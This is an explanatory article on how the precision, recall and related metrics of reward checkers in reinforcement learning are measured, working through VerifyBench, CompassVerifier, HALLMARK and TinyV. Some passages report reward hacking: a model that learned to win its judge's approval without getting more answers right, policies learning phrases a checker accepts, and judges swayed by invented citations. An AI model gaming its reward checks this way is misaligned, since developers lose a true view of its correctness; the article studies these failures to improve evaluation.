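# Measuring the precision and recall of LLM reward checkers across task domains

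## What a reward checker does and how its errors are counted

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In the older form of the method, the score came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. For tasks with a right answer, developers now often use an automatic check of whether the output is correct. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the training recipe of the model Tülu 3 and the approach's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

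A reward checker, or checker for short, is any program or model that decides whether an output earned its reward. Researchers also call it a verifier, a judge or a grader. Training follows the checker's verdicts even when they are wrong. To find out how many incorrect outputs a checker accepts and how many correct ones it rejects, researchers run it on a labelled test set, a collection of outputs whose correctness they have determined by some other means. Then they count the cases where the checker's verdict differs from the label.

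### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy receives a problem and samples several answers. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average reward for the group, then changes the policy to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a typical algorithm of this kind.

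*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes a small training setup with 32 problems per step, 8 answers to each problem, and 100 steps. If the checker accepts 2 of the 8 answers to a problem, the group's average reward is 0.25, so each accepted answer gets an "advantage" of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each rejected answer gets −0.25. The standard version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but Agnihotri and Kapoor leave that out. If all 8 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. The training procedure in *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of language models, drops such groups.

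This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. If one of the two accepted answers was wrong, it gets the same 0.75 as the right one. The mistake won't show up in the training log either, because the log records the checker's own verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on grade-school mathematics using its own judgments as the reward, in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct according to the answer key, which Zhou kept out of the training, was about 20% before and after.

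### Kinds of checker, and how each goes wrong

Gupta and Joshi sort checkers by what they do with an output. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. Execution-based checkers run the output, such as a computer program that must pass a set of tests. Model-based checkers are language models that judge the output. Developers combine these types. The Olmo 3 team trained on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, using automatic checks for some and a language-model judge for others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes hybrids, which run the tests and then use a judge to assess style or safety.

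If a problem's reference answer is 1/2, a policy that answers 0.5 is right, but a checker that compares characters finds no match and gives no reward. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often this happens by rewriting known answers into mathematically identical forms, so that every rejection is a mistake. One widely used string-based checker rejected 25.4% of the rewrites involving fractions and decimals. Two configurations of another rejected 1/2 when a full stop followed it. Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. One that Xin tested tolerates a relative difference of one part in 10,000 and accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000.

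Checkers that run the output have a different weakness: they check only what the tests exercise. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and all three tests use lists of positive numbers. A program that starts its search from zero will pass, but it will return zero for any list of negative numbers. Real test suites can be this small. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with an average of 3.1 tests per task, and an extended version with an average of 105.4. Zhang trained a model on the original tests, then audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended ones. The audit confirmed that 47.57% of them were wrong. The original tests therefore rewarded many broken programs, but failing the larger suite does not prove that a program is wrong, so labels taken from such a suite will include its errors.

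A language model acting as a judge can be swayed by an answer that is persuasive but wrong. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reported that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. The effect looks smaller in newer models. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took factual questions and rewrote the wrong answers in a confident tone ("It is definitively established that...") and the right ones in a hesitant tone. Three judges still picked the right answer in 92% to 99% of cases. Invented citations misled the judges much more than tone did. When the wrong answer cited a made-up study or institution, the same judges picked the right answer in 79%, 71% and 51% of cases, the last of which is close to chance.

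How many wrong answers a judge accepts depends heavily on what it has to do before giving a verdict. In Zhou's experiments, a judge without a reference answer accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when instructed to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first.

Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, found that its three best judges accepted a wrong answer in 60–65% of their mistakes. But Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics reward model that, in one test, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The kind of checker therefore doesn't reliably show which error it makes more often, so both kinds of error have to be counted.

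### The two-by-two table

Each of a reward checker's verdicts falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the output is correct and whether the checker accepts it. If a test set holds 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs, and the checker accepts 45 of the correct ones and 5 of the incorrect ones, the cells contain 45 true positives, 5 false negatives, 5 false positives and 45 true negatives.

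| | Output is correct | Output is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | 45 true positives (TP) | 5 false positives (FP) |
| **Checker rejects** | 5 false negatives (FN) | 45 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual metrics come from these four numbers.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of accepted outputs that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 45/50 = 0.90 |
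| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | share of correct outputs that the checker accepts | TP / (TP + FN) | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | share of incorrect outputs that the checker rejects | TN / (TN + FP) | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the two rates | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | (0.90 + 0.90)/2 = 0.90 |
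| Youden's J | true positive rate minus false positive rate (FPR = 1 − TNR) | TPR − FPR | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement with the labels, corrected for chance | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80 |

In the formula for kappa, p_o is the share of outputs on which verdict and label agree, here 90 of 100, and p_e is the share expected to agree if the checker accepted the same number of outputs but picked them at random. The checker accepts half of all outputs and half are correct, so random picking would agree with the labels on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 of them. Kappa divides the checker's improvement over random picking, p_o − p_e, by the largest improvement possible, 1 − p_e. Statisticians devised it to compare two annotators when neither is the authority, and people who build test sets still use it that way to check whether their human labellers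 agree.

Youden's J is the chance that a correct output is rewarded minus the chance that an incorrect one is. In the example these chances are 0.90 and 0.10, so J is 0.80. This gap is the signal that training has to work with; a checker with J = 0 rewards correct and incorrect outputs equally often. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive the same quantity in *Balanced Accuracy*, but use it to compare two models. If a share x of a model's outputs is correct, the checker will accept a share TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x). When x rises by 10 points, the accepted share therefore rises by J times 10 points, or 8 points in the example. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks checkers in the same order as J.

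Interpreting J as signal strength assumes that the checker's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. This assumption fails if the checker accepts any output containing a particular phrase, because the policy can learn to produce that phrase.

In the example, five of the seven metrics equal 0.90 and the other two equal 0.80 only because half the outputs are correct and the checker errs equally often in both directions. Real counts are less balanced. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested automatic grading of open-ended questions on 115 correct and 26 wrong answers. Exact matching against the reference rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser containment rule rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. The next table gives the metrics for both rules and for a useless checker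 that accepts all 100 outputs of the first example.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | TNR | F1 | Balanced accuracy | J | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accepts everything | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Exact match | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Containment | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

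The useless checker's F1 of 0.67 is misleadingly high because the formula leaves out true negatives, so it gives no credit for rejecting wrong outputs. Of the two real rules, exact matching has higher precision and a higher true negative rate, while containment does better on every other metric. People disagree about which metric should decide between them. Precision, F1 and kappa also change with the base rate, the share of outputs that are correct, even when the checker stays the same. With only 26 wrong answers, each further false positive would lower the true negative rate by almost four percentage points.

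Before computing these metrics, an evaluator has to decide which class counts as positive, because swapping the classes changes what precision measures. In reward checking the positive class is normally the correct output, but in safety work it is often the violation. If a checker returns a score, the evaluator also has to choose a cutoff for acceptance, and every metric in the table applies only to that cutoff. Some checkers also crash, and the two-by-two table has no cell for inputs without a verdict. One of the four checkers Xin audited returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten answers, and all of those verdicts were correct. Leaving out the other 12.7% makes the checker look perfect, but if the training code assigns a reward of 0 after a crash, each of them acts as a false negative in training the policy. Xin recommends reporting the share of inputs with a verdict alongside the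 accuracy.

### Why choosing the better of two outputs is a different test

A reward model is a language model that gives an output a numerical score. The usual benchmark shows it two outputs for the same prompt, one better than the other, and measures accuracy as the share of pairs in which the better output gets the higher score. Many published tests of reward models therefore do not fill in a two-by-two table. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts comparing pairs with the training of reasoning models, where a checker has to decide whether a single output is correct.

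A reward model can rank the correct answer above the incorrect one on every problem, yet have no single cutoff that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose it gives the correct answer to one problem a score of 6 and the incorrect answer a 4, and on another problem gives the correct answer a 3 and the incorrect answer a 1. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any cutoff low enough to accept the correct answer with a 3 also accepts the incorrect answer with a 4.

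The usual way of training reward models does not prevent this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model for pairwise comparisons, the probability that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between the outputs' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that adding the same constant to every score for one prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. This means the training data do not determine the absolute level of the scores.

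A developer using GRPO could still train on a reward model's raw scores without a cutoff, because GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes any constant shared by all answers to a problem. But this changes what the reward means. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, an accurate checker gives eight zeros and the policy doesn't change. A reward model still gives eight different scores, so training makes the wrong answer it scores highest more likely. Tests that pair one good output with one bad output can't detect this problem.

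The two kinds of test can rank checkers differently. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of checkers for formal mathematical proofs, uses both. Gödel-Prover-SFT scored 36.4% when it graded proofs singly and 0.8% when it compared them in pairs, while RISE-Judge scored 18.9% and 32.0%. Gödel-Prover-SFT's drop is partly due to a strict rule that gave a model credit for a pair only if it chose the same proof in either order. Even so, a developer who chose between these two models by pairwise score would have picked the one that is worse at grading single proofs.

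Pairwise tests are appropriate when the reward comes from comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor mention the Kimi K3 model, whose training used a judge that ranks candidate outputs in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. For a checker that gives each output a 1 or 0, a pairwise score does not show how often the checker misjudges a single output. For example, the judges in Yin and colleagues' test of confident tone always saw the confident wrong answer beside the hesitant right one, so the 92% to 99% figures do not give the rate at which the same judges would accept the confident wrong answer on its own.

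## VerifyBench: a balanced test set of answers with known references

VerifyBench measures the decision that a reward checker makes during training. Each item holds a question, a reference answer and one completion, meaning a model's full response to the question. The checker has to decide whether the completion is correct. The set has one correct and one incorrect completion for every question, but the checker sees them one at a time, so its verdicts fill in the two-by-two table. Yan and colleagues released it together with a harder set, VerifyBench-Hard. (Another benchmark named *VerifyBench*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, is a separate work.)

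### From 41 sources to 2,000 labelled completions

Yan and colleagues drew questions from 41 sources, sorted them by the form of the answer (a number, a mathematical expression, a multiple-choice option or a short piece of text), and kept 8,000. Using many sources keeps the quirks of a single dataset from deciding the result, and sorting by form shows which kinds of answer a checker misjudges. But the average score depends on the mix of forms they chose, so it describes a training run only if that run has a similar mix. The test also doesn't detect wrong reference answers, which would produce wrong rewards in training, because the checker and the annotators both judge against the reference.

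Next, 22 models answered every question once, giving 176,000 completions, so a checker that has adapted to one model's style gets no special advantage. The completions are fixed, though, while a policy changes as it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free checker whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers got stronger. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

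The language model Llama-3.3-70B then gave the completions provisional labels. Provisional labels spare people from reading thousands of completions to find enough of the rarer class, but they can cause the test set to overrepresent the labelling model's mistakes. Suppose that 80% of completions are correct, that the labelling model judges 95% of each class correctly, and that annotators receive equal numbers of completions it accepted and rejected. The model would be wrong about 1.3% of the completions it accepted and 17% of those it rejected, because correct completions are so common that even a small rate of wrong rejections produces a large share of all rejections. It would then be wrong on about 9% of the sample, compared with 5% of the whole pool. Another model with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes would still be wrong on 5% of the sample.

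Llama-3.3-70B scores 83.25% on the finished VerifyBench, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, scores 92.35%. This kind of selection would produce such a gap, but Llama may just be the worse judge.

Two people labelled each item, and a third decided when they disagreed. This protects against one person's slips, but less well against a shared mistake, because both annotators could see the provisional label while they worked and it may have swayed them the same way. They clearly didn't just copy it, though. If Llama gave the same verdicts in the later test, they overruled it on about 335 of the 2,000 final completions. Annotators could also skip unclear items, which keeps doubtful labels out of the set but also removes borderline answers, which a checker has to judge during training.

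Finally, Yan and colleagues cut the set down to 1,000 questions with one correct and one incorrect completion each, keeping about 1% of the completions they had collected. The pairing balances the classes and ensures that any checker that decides from the question alone scores exactly 50%, because it gives both completions the same verdict. In an unpaired set, such a checker could do fairly well by guessing that answers to hard questions are wrong.

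Pairing also excludes questions that all 22 models answered wrongly, which is a drawback because such questions matter in training. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and the checker mistakenly accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 and is the only one that training reinforces.

### What a constant verdict scores

For VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues selected completions on which five strong judges had split three to two. This time the annotators did not see provisional labels. Yan and colleagues did not balance the final set, which has 1,000 items, 291 correct and 709 incorrect.

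If π is the base rate, accuracy is a weighted average of the two rates:

accuracy = π · TPR + (1 − π) · TNR

A checker that rejects everything has a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1, so its accuracy is 1 − π.

| Strategy | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | Balanced accuracy on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50% | 29.1% | 50% |
| Reject everything | 50% | 70.9% | 50% |
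| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A checker with 70% accuracy therefore shows real skill on VerifyBench, but on VerifyBench-Hard it does no better than rejecting every answer. The five judges that selected the hard items average 60.6% on them, ten points below that baseline. Yan and colleagues report two different figures for the best checker, 72.4% in the text and 87.9% in the results table. The lower figure is only 1.5 points above the baseline, and the higher one is 17 points above it.

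In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran other checkers on VerifyBench-Hard, including a family of models they had trained to check answers, and reported accuracy and F1. These two numbers and the class counts determine the whole two-by-two table. If a checker makes E mistakes and has an F1 of F, the definition F = 2TP / (2TP + E) gives TP = F·E / (2(1 − F)), and the other cells follow. The last three columns below come from this calculation, which assumes that Liu and colleagues used all 1,000 items.

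| Checker | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 70.9% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general model) | 65.4% | 0.398 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (general model) | 78.5% | 0.617 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (general model) | 81.8% | 0.622 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| xVerify-0.5B (trained checker) | 77.9% | 0.662 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
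| CompassVerifier-32B (trained checker) | 89.7% | 0.811 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

DeepSeek-V3 is 3.3 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-72B, though the two separate correct from incorrect answers equally well. DeepSeek-V3 rejects more answers of both kinds, which raises its accuracy because 71% of the answers in the set are incorrect. The small checker xVerify-0.5B has higher balanced accuracy than both models, despite its lower accuracy. A developer who chose by accuracy would have picked DeepSeek-V3, which rejects almost half of the correct answers.

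CompassVerifier-32B leads on every measure except the true negative rate, where rejecting every answer guarantees a perfect score. But its developers ran the comparison and wrote the prompt that it and the general models used. The choice of prompt matters a great deal. With VerifyBench's own prompt, Qwen2.5-72B drops from 78.5% to about 63%, well below the score for rejecting every answer.

Class balance can also differ between parts of one test set. Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench, a benchmark with 2,817 items in seven forms of answer. (A 2026 benchmark of checkers for agents has the same name.) Overall, 38.8% of the items are correct, but this share varies widely by form. Each checker's accuracy and F1 limit the possible share of correct answers within a form, and the first row of the next table combines these limits. A checker that always gave the same verdict would do best by rejecting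 every answer in each column except multiple choice, where roughly six in ten answers are correct.

| Accuracy (%) | Number | Formula | Multiple choice | Short text | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant verdict | 57–67 | 65–73 | 60–65 | 68–77 | 85–90 |
| GPT-4.1 (general model) | 64.1 | 68.6 | 89.4 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (general model) | 68.2 | 69.5 | 85.4 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
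| xVerify-8B (trained checker) | 65.2 | 66.6 | 92.6 | 65.3 | 88.3 |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained checker) | 80.9 | 79.9 | 96.2 | 88.4 | 93.2 |

Compared with a checker that always gives the same verdict, GPT-4.1 is good at multiple choice but shows little skill on sequences or formulas. Its F1 scores follow the same pattern, at 0.91 for multiple choice, 0.43 for sequences and 0.23 for formulas. Accuracy alone would overstate its skill on sequences, where it is about as accurate as on multiple choice and much more accurate than on formulas.

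The accuracy of rule-based checkers also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. On a balanced set, a rule that never accepts a wrong answer has an accuracy of (1 + recall)/2. A recall of 0.35 therefore gives 67.5%, which is low enough to show that the rule is weak. With the class mix of VerifyBench-Hard, the same rule would score 81%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3. A rule that cannot read a given form of answer rejects every answer in that form, which gives 50% with the balanced mix and 70.9% with the VerifyBench-Hard mix.

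### Why the judges that select the items score badly on them

When five judges split three to two on whether an answer is correct, at most three of them are right, so their average accuracy on a set made only of such items cannot exceed 60%. The judges used to select VerifyBench-Hard average 60.6% on it, just above that limit. Small differences between the selection run and the scoring run could explain the excess.

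If five judges are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will split three to two on about 2.3% of items. The majority is right in 95% of those splits, so the judges' average accuracy on the selected items is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 59%. A sixth judge that is also right 95% of the time, with mistakes independent of theirs, would still score 95% on these items. It would look far better than the other five, although all six are equally good.

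Real checkers tend to make mistakes on the same items, so the score of a checker that wasn't used to select the items would fall too, though usually by less. VerifyBench-Hard can show that one such checker is better than another, but it can't fairly compare one with any of the five used in the selection.

VerifierBench has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues collected over 1.3 million responses, had Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters judge them, and discarded the responses on which the three models agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts, and the responses that got the same verdict every time went into the training data for CompassVerifier. Annotators labelled about 5,000 of the remaining responses. On the finished test set, the three Qwen2.5 models average 57.9%, 57.4% and 63.8% across four subject areas, while rejecting every response would score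 about 61%. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which wasn't used in the filtering, scores 66.6%. DeepSeek-V3 scores 79.1% even though it was used in the selection, so the effect on a model's score depends on how the model was used.

Most of the disputed responses turned out to be incorrect, so Liu and colleagues removed some of the incorrect ones to improve the balance. They suggest that language-model judges tend towards false positives, and Gupta and Joshi draw the same conclusion from disputed samples. This follows only if incorrect answers were less common among all responses than among the disputed ones. If 70% of all responses were wrong, and the judges erred equally often on right and wrong answers, about 70% of the disputed responses would be wrong too. The tendency may well be real, but showing it requires knowing what share of responses were wrong before filtering.

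### How precision depends on the base rate

Balancing makes accuracy easy to interpret, but it fixes the base rate at 50%, and precision depends on the base rate. A share π of all outputs is correct, and the checker accepts a share TPR of those. It also accepts a share FPR of the incorrect ones. Precision is the correct part of everything accepted:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

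This example applies a checker with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 to 1,000 outputs at three base rates.

| Base rate | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 0.16 |

The rule is simpler when written as odds. The odds that an accepted output is correct equal the odds before checking multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is 9 here. At a base rate of 50%, odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and at 2%, odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49.

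A policy that starts on hard problems with 2% of its answers correct and improves to 50% moves from the bottom of this table to the top. At the start, five out of six rewards go to wrong answers. Youden's J stays at 0.80 throughout, because a correct answer is always nine times as likely to earn the reward as an incorrect one. It is unsettled whether a developer should worry more about precision or J, and Gupta and Joshi found recommendations for both. They also describe a code generation experiment in which J did not capture all of the damage from checker errors. Two noisy checkers had the same J of 0.3, but the policy reached 16.0 when most mistakes were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a checker without added noise.

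Measuring precision directly on a random sample of the policy's outputs is usually a poor use of labelling effort. At a base rate of 2%, a sample of 1,000 has about 20 correct outputs, and each one that the checker misjudges changes measured recall by five percentage points. With 500 correct and 500 incorrect outputs, each mistake changes either recall (TPR) or FPR by 0.2 points. It is better to measure TPR and FPR on a balanced set, estimate the base rate separately, and calculate precision from all three.

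The checker's acceptance rate gives a rough estimate of the base rate without further labels. The share a of outputs that it accepts is the denominator of the precision formula, so π = (a − FPR)/J. With the rates above, an acceptance rate of 11.6% gives (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 2%. When correct outputs are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the false positive rate is actually 0.11, the same acceptance rate implies a base rate of 0.8%.

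### Citation checking: the same checkers at 54% and at 2%

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests tools that look for invented or falsified references in scientific papers. The benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries, and its public development set has 513 valid entries and 606 hallucinated ones. A true positive is a hallucinated entry that the tool flags, so precision is the share of flagged entries that are hallucinated. A person has to review every flag, so low precision creates more work for reviewers.

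About 54% of the entries in the development set are hallucinated. For real submissions, Kim and colleagues assume about 2%.

| Tool | Fabrications flagged | Valid entries flagged | F1 on the test set | Precision on the test set | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.63 | 92% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.89 | 87% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.77 | 71% | 4.0% |
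| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.73 | 61% | 2.6% |

Seven out of eight flags from Opus 4.7 are justified on the test set, but only about one in nine would be at a base rate of 2%. The tools rank the same by precision at every base rate, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of the two rates. F1 ranks them differently, putting DeepSeek-V3.2 above Gemini 2.5 Pro, although at 2% a flag from Gemini is six times as likely to be right. Gemini achieves this precision by flagging fewer than half of the fabrications, so a journal more concerned about missed fabrications than wasted reviews might still prefer Opus 4.7.

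The 2% figure is uncertain. Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) at a machine learning conference. Since each paper cites many works, the share of fabricated entries should be lower than 1.1%, unless the audit missed most fabrications. If 0.5% of entries are fabricated, the precision of Opus 4.7 falls to 2.9%.

Precision depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. Suppose a developer used Opus 4.7 to reward a policy for valid citations, and 98% of the policy's citations were valid. The checker would accept 84.6% of the valid citations and 9.4% of the fabricated ones, so its precision would be 99.8%. Accepting every citation would give a precision of 98%.

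All these conversions assume that the two error rates measured on the test set also hold in use. HALLMARK spreads its fabrications roughly evenly over 14 types, but 40 of the 72 real cases that Kim and colleagues classified were of a single type, a plausible but entirely invented reference. The overall detection rate could therefore be quite different on real papers. False positive rates also vary. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of valid entries in the development set, but 75.9% in a set of papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent to be in its training data. At the higher rate, even a tool that caught every fabrication would have a precision of 2.6% at a base rate of 2%.

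## Answer checkers in mathematics and science, by form of answer

The conversions in the previous section apply a checker's error rates to a new base rate, but the error rates depend on the form of the answer. A rule that handles whole numbers perfectly may reject every set or unreduced fraction. An average over many kinds of answer hides these differences.

### Rules and models on the same answers

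In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (now titled *From Accuracy to Robustness*), Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based and model-based checkers on a fixed set of answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. The next table gives the recall of three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column comes from a fifth dataset, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

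| Recall | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mean of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

These results match the ranges from Gupta and Joshi in the previous section, but their range for mathematics covers only averages. Recall on single datasets runs from 0.78 to 0.95. Verl mostly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX, the notation models usually use for formulas. Math-Verify has the highest average in mathematics but accepts fewer than half of the correct science answers.

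Rules rejected correct answers such as 45° when the reference was π/4, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 when the reference was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4". Math-Verify's recall was also lower on answers from the reasoning models, averaging 0.92, than on answers from weaker models. A test set built from a weak policy's answers can therefore overstate the checker's recall later in training.

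Precision was between 0.98 and 1.00 everywhere, partly because many of the answers were correct. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels, and on Skywork-OR1 they agreed with it at a kappa of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.97. If people and GPT-4o accept about the same share π of answers, then (1 − F1)/(1 − kappa) = 1 − π, so about two thirds of these answers were correct. Math-Verify's precision of 0.988 means that the odds of an accepted answer being correct are 82 to 1. The odds before checking were 2 to 1, so the true positive rate is about 41 times the false positive rate. If only 2% of answers were correct, the same ratio would give odds of 41 to 49 and a precision of 0.46.

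Even this estimate is uncertain. Based on the same agreement figures, people and GPT-4o disagreed on about 4% of the answers, while only 1.2% of the answers Math-Verify accepted count as false positives, and some of those may be labelling mistakes. The labels are good enough to show that the rules reject many correct answers, but too noisy to measure a false positive rate of one or two percent.

Huang and colleagues tested language models as checkers twice, once on all the answers and once on only those Math-Verify had rejected. The figures below are averages over the four mathematics datasets.

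| Checker | Precision, all answers | Recall, all answers | Precision, rejected answers | Recall, rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 0.99 | 0.93 | none accepted | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general model) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| general-verifier (trained checker) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Math-Verify both have a recall of 0.93 on all answers, but they miss different ones. Qwen2.5-7B accepts about half (0.51) of the correct answers that Math-Verify rejects, so a checker that accepts whatever either of them accepts should have a recall of 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.51 = 0.97. Huang and colleagues measured 0.96. The trained and untrained models also have similar recalls on all answers, 0.97 and 0.93, because most of the answers are easy. On the correct answers that Math-Verify rejects, their recalls are 0.86 and 0.51. A developer who wants a model as a second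 check behind a rule should compare candidates on the answers that the rule rejects.

### What a share of rejections measures

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejected answers, on a much larger scale. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of over 250,000 problems four times, and kept the 226,000 answers that followed the required format but were rejected by Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok-3-mini, then judged these answers against the references. Both models called 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct.

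This figure is the share of rejections that were mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi report it that way, but the abstract of *TinyV* applies it to all of the model's responses. The false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, must be much lower. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million answers. If the checker accepted the other 774,000 and all of them were correct, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 774,000 were wrong or had no answer in the required format. The 10% estimate corresponds to a recall of 0.90, close to what Huang and colleagues found for other rules.

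The share of rejections that are mistaken depends heavily on the base rate. For a checker with a recall of 0.90 that never accepts a wrong answer, it changes as follows:

| Base rate | Correct answers rejected, per 1,000 answers | Wrong answers rejected | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86 | 140 | 38% |
| 50% | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 900 | 1% |

Xu and colleagues' figure therefore depends as much on how easy the problems are as on how good the checker is. Readers can use this share to compare two checkers only if both judge the same answers.

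The labels also limit what the audit can show. Xu and colleagues checked by hand 200 of the 87,000 answers they counted as mistaken rejections and found only one that was wrong, so the count probably includes few false cases. They did not check the other 139,000 answers in the same way, so the 38.5% is best read as a lower bound. If one in ten of those answers was correct, the share of mistaken rejections would be 45%.

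Requiring two models to agree suits that purpose because it keeps wrong answers out of the count, though it misses some correct ones. It is less suitable for measuring a new checker. If the checker accepts a correct answer that one of the two models missed, that would be counted as a false positive. A checker trained on these labels, as the small TinyV model was, could repeat the labellers' mistakes and score well for doing so. The audit also leaves out every answer that Prime Verifier accepted, so it cannot be used to measure that checker's false positives.

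According to Grok's classification, the most common cause of mistaken rejections was a difference in language, where the answer or the reference contained words, followed by formatting and notation. For problems from a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejections were mistakes.

### Labels certified by construction

A test set needs no labeller if its builder already knows the right verdict. Xin's September 2026 audit applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers. Some are the equivalent rewrites described earlier, so every rejection is a false negative. Others change the answer's meaning, for example by adding one to an integer, so every acceptance is a false positive. Xin calls these labels certified. They take almost no effort to produce, which let Xin collect 307,420 verdicts and report each kind of rewrite separately.

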